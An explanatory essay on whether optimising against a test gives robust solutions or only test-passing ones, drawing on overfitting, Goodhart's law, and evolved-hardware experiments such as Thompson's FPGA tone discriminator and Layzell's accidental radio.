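# Does optimising against a test produce robust solutions or only solutions that pass the test?

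## The question and the terms it needs

Optimisation against a test is a way of getting a solution to a problem without designing one. A process produces many candidates, a program or instrument scores each one, and the process keeps the high scorers and builds the next candidates from them. According to Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, several computer scientists arrived at this independently in the 1950s and 1960s, when they tried evolution as a tool for engineering problems such as shaping airfoils. A similar loop now produces neural networks and the AI systems that write software and prove theorems.

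The search guarantees only that the winning solution scored well on the test. The people who set it up usually used the score as a stand-in for something more, such as a circuit that works in any room or a program that is correct for every user. The question is when the winning solution also meets that goal and when it only scores well.

### Terms

An *optimiser* is any process that generates candidates and keeps those that score better. Examples include simulated evolution, gradient training (adjusting a neural network's parameters in small steps that improve its score), and sampling a thousand answers from a language model and keeping the best. The *test* is the external measurement used to decide which candidates to keep. Researchers in evolutionary computing call it a fitness function, those in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) call it a reward, and programmers call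 it a test suite. A *verifier*, such as a proof checker, is a test that checks a stated mathematical condition exactly. The *evaluator* is the program or apparatus that runs the test and returns the score. It needs its own name because it can be faulty even when the test as written is fine. The *target* is what the designers want, and the test is a measurement of it.

*Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes a navigation problem that shows how much a test can differ from its target. A robot has to get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Each candidate is a string of 200 bits, two per move, and the evaluator runs the robot through the moves and counts how many steps from the exit it ends up. The test and target are almost the same if the designers want a route to this exit. But if they want a robot that can find its way out of buildings, a perfect score is very little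 evidence of success, because the winning string is a fixed list of moves that involves no sensing and fails if the exit is moved.

An *unintended pass* is a candidate that scores well on the test without meeting the target. A *robust solution* still meets the target on inputs and under conditions the test did not include. AI researchers call behaviour *specification gaming* when it satisfies the letter of a stated objective but not its intent, and *reward hacking* when that objective is a reward. Reward hacking also has formal definitions.

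*Overfitting* is fitting the particular cases in a test so closely that the fit fails on other cases. In *Learning From Data*, Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin (2012) fit curves to fifteen noisy points from a 10th-order polynomial. The best 10th-order fit has an error of 0.034 on those points and 9.00 elsewhere, compared with 0.050 and 0.127 for the best parabola. Anyone choosing by error on the fifteen points would pick the 10th-order fit, whose error elsewhere is about seventy times larger, even though the true curve is also a 10th-order polynomial.

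The usual defence is a *held-out test*, a test of the same target that played no part in choosing the candidate. That condition matters because selection inflates scores. Abu-Mostafa and colleagues set an exercise in which a computer flips 1,000 fair coins ten times each and picks the one with the fewest heads. There is a 62% chance that at least one coin shows no heads. The chosen coin is still fair, so it will average five heads in ten further flips, which serve as the held-out test.

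A held-out test can become less reliable if people keep checking it and adjusting their candidates, since the test then influences which candidate they choose. The damage may be milder than feared. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions, where contestants could check a public ranking repeatedly but a separate test, used once, decided the final order. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

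Machine-learning vocabulary can be confusing here because a training set is a test in the sense defined above. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the field as based on splitting data into a training set, which model builders can use however they like, and a test set, which is used to rank the results. That test set is a held-out test, at least until model builders start competing on it.

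### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A *genetic algorithm* is an optimiser that keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. John Holland invented it in the 1960s and developed it with students and colleagues at the University of Michigan. Mitchell works through one round by hand with a population of four eight-bit strings, scoring each string by the number of ones it contains.

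1. The evaluator scores four random strings. 00000110 gets 2, 11101110 gets 6, 00100000 gets 1 and 00110100 gets 3.
2. Selection picks the parents. Each string gets a slice of a roulette wheel in proportion to its score, so the best string holds half the wheel. Four spins pair it first with the string that scored 3 and then with the string that scored 1. The string that scored 2 drops out by bad luck.
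3. In crossover, each pair has a 70% chance of swapping everything after a random position. The first pair swaps after the first bit and yields 10110100 and 01101110. The second pair happens not to swap, and its offspring are exact copies.
4. Mutation flips each bit with a small probability, typically one in a thousand. In the worked round it flips the sixth bit of 10110100 and the first bit of the copied 11101110.
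5. The four offspring replace the old population.

That is one generation. The new scores are 3, 5, 1 and 5, so the average has risen from 3 to 3.5, although the best string has been lost. A run typically takes 50 to 500 generations or more.

Once the run has started, the designers' goals influence the population only through the score. Everything else about the winner comes from the starting strings, how the strings encode candidates, the operators that vary them, and chance. This does no harm in Mitchell's toy problem, because the number of ones is the only thing that matters there.

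### A test with eight winners

A test may measure only part of its target. Suppose the target is the majority function of three bits x, y and z, which returns 1 when at least two of them are 1. There are eight possible inputs, and a function can return 0 or 1 on each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Suppose the test contains five of the inputs, 000, 001, 010, 110 and 111, for which the correct answers are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. A function passes if it gives those five answers, whatever it returns on the other three inputs, so 2³ = 8 functions pass.

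| Function that passes | Output on 011 | Output on 100 | Output on 101 | Untested inputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| x AND (y OR z) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 011 |
| y AND (x OR z) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| x OR (y AND z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| x AND y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 011, 101 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 011, 100 |
| y if z is 1, otherwise x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100, 101 |
| x AND (y OR NOT z) | 0 | 1 | 0 | all three |

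All eight score five out of five, and no other way of marking those five answers would separate them. A random pick from the table gets half the untested inputs right on average, the same as tossing a coin. Abu-Mostafa and colleagues use an example of the same size to argue that nothing certain can be concluded from data alone about a function outside the data. If the tested inputs are drawn at random, probable conclusions are possible, and statistical bounds relate the sample size to the likely error.

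The functions in the table all get the same score, so the optimiser's own bias determines which one it returns. "x AND y" needs one logic gate, where a usual circuit for majority needs four, and it is wrong on 011 and 101. Copying x needs no gate and also passes. An optimiser that favours small circuits will therefore tend to return a wrong answer. An optimiser that proposed only symmetric functions would always find majority from the same five test cases, because majority is the only function in the table that treats its three inputs alike. A genetic algorithm that stored each candidate as a string of eight outputs would have neither bias. Three of the eight positions would never affect the score, so the bits in them would drift.

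Larger experiments show the same thing. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained learners on 64 of the 128 possible inputs to a seven-bit function. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, functions that fit those 64 inputs perfectly. A learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Neural networks with a strong bias towards simple functions did much better when the target was simple. When the researchers weakened that bias by widening the spread of the starting weights, the networks still fitted all 64 training inputs but made significantly more errors on the rest. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets. As the three-bit example shows, a bias towards simplicity can also favour the wrong function when one simpler than the target passes the test.

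The bias can be just as strong in simulated evolution. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues evolved self-assembling shapes and gave the top score to any shape of 16 blocks. More than 13 million shapes tie for that score. The 17 most symmetric are roughly a millionth of the total, yet they made up about 30% of the outcomes, because random mutation produces symmetric shapes far more often than irregular ones.

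### Three routes to an unintended pass

The wrong functions in the table pass the test because they give wrong outputs only on inputs it leaves out. Adding 011, 100 and 101 to the test would eliminate them all.

A candidate can also pass the test by relying on physical or simulated conditions that the designers did not model. Suppose the candidates are devices on a bench, and the evaluator always presents the five inputs in the order given above. A timer with no connection to the inputs gets full marks if it outputs 0 three times and 1 from then on. This timer is not in the count of eight, which includes only candidates whose output depends on x, y and z alone. Testing all eight inputs in a fixed order would not prevent this, since a timer with a longer pattern could still pass, but shuffling the order would. A circuit evolved in the 1990s that could tell two tones apart also depended on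 unmodelled conditions, in its case physical properties of its chip.

The last route is a fault in the evaluator. If the scoring program counts a crash as a pass, or leaves the file of correct answers where a candidate program can read it, a candidate can score five out of five without computing any answers. Even a written test that covers every input and condition can't prevent this until someone repairs the evaluator.

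### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Social scientists described the gap between a measure and its purpose well before AI researchers did. Goodhart's law, as Goodhart (2006) words it, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Campbell's law, proposed by the psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the processes it is supposed to monitor.

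Charles Goodhart, a British economist, had central banks in mind. They picked as their target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and the relationship then broke down most severely for the measures they had picked. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, Goodhart calls the remark, made at a conference in Sydney in 1975, a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The version most people quote is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Strathern's "target" is a test in the vocabulary above.)

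Both laws concern people, who know about the measure and have reasons to manipulate it. The three-bit example involves no such motive. A blind search returns "x AND y" because that solution passes the test and is easy to reach.

The law also does not hold everywhere. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that it depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. If very large discrepancies are not too rare (a long tail), the highest scores go increasingly to candidates with a huge discrepancy, which need not be any good. They call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), earlier formal work found that the outcome depends on how thick the tail of the discrepancy is relative to that of the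 goal. So a gap between test and target does not by itself show that more optimisation will make things worse.

### Robustness and understanding

Debates about these cases often conflate whether the solution is robust with whether anyone, or anything, understands the problem as a result.

Even for a function of three bits, whether a solution is correct is a separate question from whether someone understands it. A table that lists the outputs of the majority function for inputs 000 to 111, as 00010111, is correct on every input, but someone could use it for years without noticing that it computes the majority. An engineer can fully understand "x AND y", but it gives the wrong majority output on 011 and 101.

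The second question also needs dividing, because the understanding people gain is separate from any understanding in the artefact. People can learn from a failure as well as from a success. An engineer who works out why "x AND y" passed will see that the test never set x to 1 and y to 0, which is also why copying x passed. The engineer can then use that knowledge, which the circuit does not contain, to write a better test.

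For the artefact, the question is whether anything inside the winning circuit, program or network counts as understanding. Compare the stored table with a circuit that adds up the ones and checks whether the sum reaches two. Their outputs are identical, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. But the adding circuit has parts that correspond to the idea of a majority, and an engineer could extend its method to five or seven bits, whereas the table would have to be rewritten from scratch. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such a structure amounts to understanding. A network could also contain one that nobody has found, and the people who trained it would then have a robust solution without having learned why it works.

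## Circuits evolved on real chips

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to design an electronic circuit and scored every candidate on a physical chip instead of in a simulation. Any physical property of the chip or the room could therefore affect the score, even if Thompson had not thought of it.

Human engineers deliberately keep such effects out of their circuits. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output soon settles near the top or bottom of its voltage range. According to Gordon and Bentley's review *On Evolvable Hardware*, digital designers treat those two extremes as 1 and 0, and usually rely on a clock signal to give the gates time to settle before each step. If designers follow these rules, the manufacturer guarantees that the circuit will work on any chip of the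 same type over a stated range of conditions. Thompson dropped the rules to see whether a search could find useful circuits that they rule out. His circuit had no clock, and signals could loop back through the gates at any time.

### The tone discriminator

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of identical cells that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) used a Xilinx XC6216, which had 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs, or select one signal from several, and it exchanged signals with its four neighbours. The experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that described a complete circuit. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could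 try any of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings, though it scored at most 250,000 of them.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave (a signal that switches between a low and a high voltage) from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock or an external timing component would have made this easy. Without them, the circuit had to tell periods of 1 millisecond from periods of 0.1 milliseconds using cells that pass on a signal in a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster. Thompson reports that many people thought this was impossible.

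The algorithm started from 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 by crossover and mutation, flipping 2.7 bits per string on average. To score a string, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded the circuit and fed it ten half-second bursts, five at each frequency. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, and the computer combined the ten readings as follows:

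fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scored well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the two tones. The bursts came in a new random order each time, which guarded against timers like the one in the three-bit example.

In earlier experiments the evaluator registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, and the search failed. Thompson's explanation is that a population can evolve towards a solution only if the score rewards very small improvements. The constants k₁ and k₂ correct for a very slight difference in how the waves were integrated at the two frequencies. A plain wire from input to output is high half the time at either frequency, so it should score zero. With both constants set to 1, however, the difference caused the search to get stuck on such wires.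 Thompson adjusted k₁ and k₂ to 1/30730.746 and 1/30527.973, so that a plain wire scored zero.

The run took two to three weeks, almost all of it spent measuring each candidate for five seconds. An oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, showed what the best circuit was doing at each stage.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 V | steady 5 V |
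| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high | mostly low |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |

The last spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run after generation 5,000. He writes that some of the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", because the cells were working as amplifiers with continuously varying voltages rather than as logic gates. Between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the high and low outputs changed places. This did not affect the score, because the formula uses only the size of the difference between them. Thompson had deliberately allowed either arrangement, on the principle that solutions are easier to find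 when there are more of them.

### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson next looked for the cells that mattered. He traced every path that could possibly lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the circuit. A program then clamped cells at random, holding each one's output at a constant 0 or 1, and released a cell if the score fell. This left 32 working cells.

A few of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without harm had no path to the output. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. For the ones in the top left corner the effect was small. Clamping one of them produced a few unwanted pulses or a slight delay before the output changed, and the automatic search missed these losses until it had clamped several such cells and they had added up. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes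 at a time to catch them. One cell in the bottom right was different. Clamping it badly degraded the circuit, although its output went nowhere. (Two of the circuit's working connections did pass through that cell.)

Both popular and research accounts have exaggerated Thompson's results. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) states that the circuit used 37 cells, that five of them were disconnected from the rest, and that it could no longer tell the tones apart if Thompson disabled any one of the five. Thompson's paper reports 32 cells and describes a severe effect for only one of the unconnected cells. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, states that the circuit works only at the laboratory's temperature, but Thompson measured perfect operation over a range of 10°C.

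### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, then analysed the circuit for months. They called the way it worked "bizarre", as Gordon and Bentley recount, but by 1999 they had explained a good part of it.

They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. It had three parts, all with feedback loops that digital designers would avoid. It also had many gates in which one input can fix the output regardless of the others, as a 0 does in an AND gate. When the circuit's input goes high, these gates cut all the loops in two of the parts within 20 nanoseconds, and those parts then stay still until the input drops. The third part is a loop that feeds its output back to itself, which holds the whole circuit's output steady.

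The output changes only immediately after the input drops from high to low. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit also responds correctly to isolated pulses, which the test never included. It therefore distinguishes the tones by how long the input stays high, which is 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz.

Nothing seemed to happen in the circuit during an input pulse. Power consumption fell to its resting level, the internal signals that the two researchers managed to monitor did not change, and a detector they built to catch very short pulses circulating in the loops found none. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input pulse ending, the output depended on its length.

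Thompson and Layzell learned more by tracing the evolutionary run back to the first circuit that responded to frequency. After each pulse, this ancestor oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had the same logic diagram but always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits differed only in details that make no logical difference, such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored. A similar oscillator remains in one part of the final circuit. It starts up differently after long and short pulses, and the other two parts turn the first 100 nanoseconds of its oscillation into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well enough to reproduce it in simulation.

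That also explained the unconnected cells. They all sit on or next to the paths that carry the oscillator's signal to the rest of the circuit, where small delays matter a great deal. Changing those delays in the simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells.

They couldn't explain how the length of a pulse sets the starting state of the oscillator. They had ruled out hidden circuit activity and the circuit's own heat. Their best guess was that charge might build up or drain away slowly during the pulse because of parasitic capacitance, the small capacity for storing charge that any wire or transistor has, intended or not. A digital simulation of the whole circuit never worked, and neither did a copy built from separate small chips, so the effect must come from the way the FPGA implements the circuit.

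Even this partial explanation gave evidence of long-term reliability that the test could not. A circuit can pass a five-second test, work for a week and then start to misbehave, and circuits with feedback can do this without any outside disturbance. Thompson and Layzell showed that every high half-cycle of the input forces the entire circuit back into the same logical state, and concluded that long-term failures of this kind were very unlikely.

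### Other frequencies, temperatures and chips

Thompson also measured how the circuit behaved under conditions that had played no part in the scoring.

The circuit also worked well on frequencies other than the two test tones, so it had not simply matched those tones. At its normal temperature, the output was a steady 5 volts for every frequency tested above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for every one below 1.6 kHz. In between, it switched rapidly between the two and spent more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. Both test tones lay well outside this middle range.

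Temperature shifted that region. During evolution the surface of the chip was at 31.2°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over this whole range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled the chip to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone rose to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. The circuit's only time reference is the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature, so he thought it unreasonable to expect more.

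He then loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The score of the best circuit fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered completely. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit again scored lower, but another member worked perfectly. Layzell later studied a related effect, in which another member of the population still works after a fault has disabled the best one. He called it populational fault tolerance.

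In 1996 Thompson did not know whether the circuit would work on another chip of the same model, but he suspected that it would not. Later trials partly confirmed this, as the circuit performed worse on a different chip. Gordon and Bentley describe the design as not portable.

Whether this counts as an unintended pass depends on the target. The winner easily met the target of telling two tones apart in one corner of one chip in a laboratory, but it fell short as a design to copy onto other chips or use on a hot day. There was no reason to expect otherwise from the test, because every candidate ran in the same place on the same chip. A circuit that depended on that chip's exact delays scored just as well as one that would have worked on any chip.

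### Evolution under varied operating conditions

Thompson proposed changing the test without restricting evolution's freedom. He planned to keep about ten chips from different production batches at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score each candidate circuit on its ability to work on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. He saw "good reason" to expect success but was not certain of it, because the chips could not cover every combination of conditions.

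Thompson later carried out a version of this plan with five chips. His apparatus, the Evolvatron, exposed the circuits to controlled conditions while they evolved. Gordon and Bentley list the conditions he specified: temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load, and position on the chip. Thompson took the final population from the original experiment and evolved it further on the five chips, which he kept at the limits of these conditions. He found "a level of robustness" in four of the five cases.

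The result is encouraging, although testing a circuit at the limits of a range does not guarantee that it behaves well everywhere inside it. Gordon and Bentley infer that something about the genetic algorithm and this type of chip favoured circuits that generalise. They also note that varying the test does not always work, since a similar approach had failed with evolved multipliers.

Thompson and Layzell then ran the experiment with a 6 MHz clock signal added, which a circuit could use or ignore, and again scored the candidates under a range of conditions. The circuit that evolved used the clock, and it behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as it did in reality. The simulation of the original circuit had never worked. Nothing in the set-up required the new circuit to be digital, but a circuit that relies on the clock has the advantage under varied conditions, because the clock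 signal is the same everywhere while physical quirks differ between chips and temperatures.

The new circuit was still unusual. In simulation, it produced many transient signals that a human designer would normally avoid. Thompson hypothesised that evolution can find circuits that people would not consider but that are digital, and therefore robust and portable.

Circuits can depend just as heavily on the peculiarities of a simulator. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in the SPICE simulator but, Gordon and Bentley report, could not build them. One common reason is that simulators allow currents far higher than real components can carry. The simulator also kept every circuit at exactly 27°C, so nothing favoured designs that would work at other temperatures. Adrian Stoica and colleagues had the opposite problem with transistor networks that worked on the chip but failed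 in simulation. They solved this by scoring some of the circuits in each generation on real hardware and the rest in simulation, which favours designs that work in both.

### Modern chips

Research of this kind almost stopped around the turn of the century. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) attributes this partly to Xilinx discontinuing the XC6200 series, whose configuration format was public. Manufacturers had begun to encrypt the formats of newer chips, so outsiders could not set individual bits and know what they did. In 2015 engineers presented a complete reverse-engineered description of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA, which made the old experiments possible again.

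Whitley and colleagues first measured how much supposedly identical chips differ. They designed a simple ring of cells by hand, around which a signal circulates, and loaded it onto four iCE40 chips in the same room. The ring oscillated at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Any circuit that relies on the delays of its own cells to keep time is subject to this variation.

Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator without a clock. The evaluator counted pulses for one second and gave a score of 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n the number of pulses. One circuit reached the maximum score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output was a high voltage with dips at irregular intervals, and repeated measurements were as much as 100 Hz above or below the target. This is an unintended pass if the goal was a steady oscillator. The score depended only on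 the number of pulses, so unevenly spaced pulses could score as well as regular ones. Whitley and colleagues suggest that one second of measurement may have been too short to enforce regularity. They also consider whether the cause was the steepness of the scoring formula or the smaller scale of modern chips.

This circuit was also far more fragile than Thompson's. On two other chips of the same model it produced no measurable output, and on another it oscillated at about 30 kHz with a different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero. After refrigeration to 7°C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes. In both cases the evolved behaviour returned at normal temperature. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and these temperatures are much further from normal than Thompson's.

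In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), Clemens Fritzsch, Jorn Hoffmann and Martin Bogdan repeated the tone discriminator experiment on an iCE40. They mapped the layout of the old Xilinx chip onto the new one and evolved a working circuit. Their method reconfigures the chip at more than 130 times the rate of previous approaches. Whitley and colleagues had needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate. Faster loading makes it more practical to score every candidate under several conditions instead of one.

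*Evolution in Materio* reports an experiment, loosely based on Thompson's, that used a physical material instead of an FPGA. The device had to distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz, and its score was the percentage of samples in which the output was on the correct side of a threshold. Some attempts failed, but one produced a working discriminator.

### Oscillators and an accidental radio

Layzell built a different machine for evolving circuits, the evolvable motherboard, which has programmable switches that can connect whatever components the experimenter plugs in. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe how he used it to evolve oscillators from ten transistors. The target was a steady 25 kHz signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that charges and discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell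 wanted to see whether evolution could do without them.

The evaluator took 20 samples of the output at intervals of 100 microseconds, so it observed each circuit for about two milliseconds. The score was:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and a otherwise

In this formula, a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 sampled frequencies, and k is a constant. The long expression rewards a frequency that is close to 25 kHz and steady. The a at the front rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell had added it because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so rewarding only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation gave the search nothing to start from.

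Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing a frequency within 1% of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency. As with Thompson's circuit, it is only partly clear how they work. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the expected parasitic capacitance did not oscillate. The programmable switches almost certainly contribute, but researchers can probe only their external connections.

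Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope they showed a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were radios, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The a term made this possible because from the start it rewarded circuits for amplifying any signal. A circuit that amplified enough could then also earn the frequency term if the signal it picked up held steady for the two-millisecond measurement.

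A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open programmable switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near them.

Layzell had set the formula's 60 Hz limit so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply would not count as an oscillation, but nobody had thought of signals from the computers. Because the formula measures only the output, it would have given a steady 25 kHz signal the same credit whether the circuit generated it or received it. The radios' 10 to 50 millivolts would not, however, have met the stricter criterion for a successful run.

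In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to watch them. The oscilloscope gave current a path to ground through a resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuits had evolved with that path in place and depended on it. When he simulated one of them with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, it worked.

Some of the evolved oscillators ran well until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, then stopped despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering. When Layzell reloaded these circuits, they worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell think the circuits relied on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only this order created. The tiny disturbance from unplugging the iron was presumably enough to destroy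 that condition.

The radio passed a test meant to select a 25 kHz oscillator, but Bird and Layzell are more interested in it as a new sensor. Research on the evolution of sensors mostly uses simulations, and the person who writes a simulation must decide in advance which features of the environment can affect a simulated creature and how. Evolution can adjust the sensors within those limits, but it cannot discover a kind of signal that the program leaves out. Nobody had given the transistor circuits a radio input. The aerial came from parts of the board that were there for another purpose, much as the small bones of the mammalian ear descend from bones that once supported the gills of fish.

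Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that acquired sensors in this way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask placed platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. Pask supplied more current whenever the system responded as he wanted, and in about half a day he had trained it to tell a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one. Bird and Layzell argue that his device and the radio share the features that new sensors require: both exist in the physical world, and their parts have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of stimulus.

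The argument is a convincing account of what evolution on real hardware can produce, but a designer who needs an oscillator still has no reason to accept a radio, since the signal would vanish when someone switched off the computers. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that circuits like these do not always generalise, and compare them to organisms that specialise in a very stable environment. They write that restricting the search would make the circuits easier to understand but would also give up the possible advantages of unconventional designs, such as new sensors. Thompson's experiments with varied conditions suggest a less drastic way to get robust circuits, which is to leave the designs unrestricted and vary the surroundings during the test.

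## Logic circuits tested on some of their inputs

Thompson's tone discriminator relied on physical effects that nobody had modelled. Researchers can rule out such effects by evolving logic circuits in a simulator, where every gate follows its truth table exactly. If a circuit has no feedback loops and the evaluator works properly, a circuit that passes the test can be wrong only on untested inputs. The designers also know the correct output for every input, so they can count the mistakes of any circuit that passes.

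### Multipliers and square roots

In 1998 Julian Miller and Peter Thomson evolved circuits to multiply two three-bit numbers. Such a circuit takes two numbers from 0 to 7, so it has 64 possible inputs, and it gives their product as six bits. If a test omits only ten of these inputs, 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) different functions pass it, by the same counting that gave eight winners in the majority example.

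Miller and Thomson scored their circuits on part of the table and, as Gordon and Bentley report, did not get a general multiplier. They then drew a new random set of inputs in every generation, so that over a long run the population would be tested on much more of the table, but that failed too. Gordon and Bentley infer that evolution had "little memory" in this problem. A mutation that spoils the answer to 5 × 7 does not lower a circuit's score in a generation whose sample omits 5 × 7, and the circuit's descendants may take over the population before that input comes up again.

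Imamura, Foster and Krings also found it extremely difficult to evolve fully correct multipliers without the full truth table. According to Gordon (2005), in *Exploiting Development to Enhance the Scalability of Hardware Evolution*, they reasoned that every row of a multiplier's table carries as much information as any other, so testing some rows cannot make up for leaving out others. They expected better results on problems with many "don't care" values, where parts of the data have no bearing on the answer. Gordon adds that real-world pattern recognition data contain this kind of redundancy, which would explain why evolved image and signal classifiers often do well on new cases.

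McGregor (2005), in *How Do Evolved Digital Logic Circuits Generalise Successfully?*, disputes the general claim and reports experiments in which evolved arithmetic circuits generalised to inputs not used during their evolution. McGregor tentatively explains this by the regular structure of binary arithmetic, assuming that evolution explores the possible circuits with little bias. The conflict with Miller and Thomson may be smaller than it looks, because a circuit can do much better than chance on unseen inputs without being the fully correct multiplier they wanted.

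In *Evolving Digital Electronic Circuits for Real-Valued Function Generation using a Genetic Algorithm*, Miller and Thomson (1998) had more success with a different target, circuits for square roots and sines of numbers from 0.00 to 0.99, using four bits for each decimal place. Some of the square-root circuits were acceptable even though the test left out some inputs. According to Gordon and Bentley, this happened when the missing cases concerned low-order bits, which counted for less in the score.

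The square root of 0.50 is about 0.71, which the circuit should output as 0111 0001. An error in the last bit gives 0.70, which is close enough for many purposes, while an error in the second bit gives 0.31. A multiplier that gives 34 for 5 × 7 also has only its last bit wrong, but it fails if the target is exact multiplication. So the square-root circuits generalised partly because small errors in a square root are acceptable.

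Miller and colleagues evolved correct two-bit and three-bit multipliers, which were much more compact than conventional designs. By comparing evolved one-bit and two-bit adders, they also worked out the principle of the ripple adder, in which each stage passes its carry to the next. Engineers already knew this principle, but nobody had built it into the search. A person who understands it can design an adder for numbers of any length, whereas the evolved two-bit adder can add only two-bit numbers.

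### Proving a sorting network correct

Testing every input soon becomes impossible as circuits grow. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 input pins, which has 2⁸⁰ possible inputs. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 38 billion years. For sorting networks, however, a theorem shows that a much smaller test is enough.

A sorting network sorts numbers using a fixed list of comparators. The numbers enter on parallel wires, and each comparator connects two wires and swaps their numbers if they are in the wrong order. Because the list of comparisons never depends on the data, these networks are convenient to build in hardware. Sixteen numbers can arrive in 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, different orders.

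The *zero-one principle* states that a network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will correctly sort any sequence of numbers. A network with 16 inputs therefore needs only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests.

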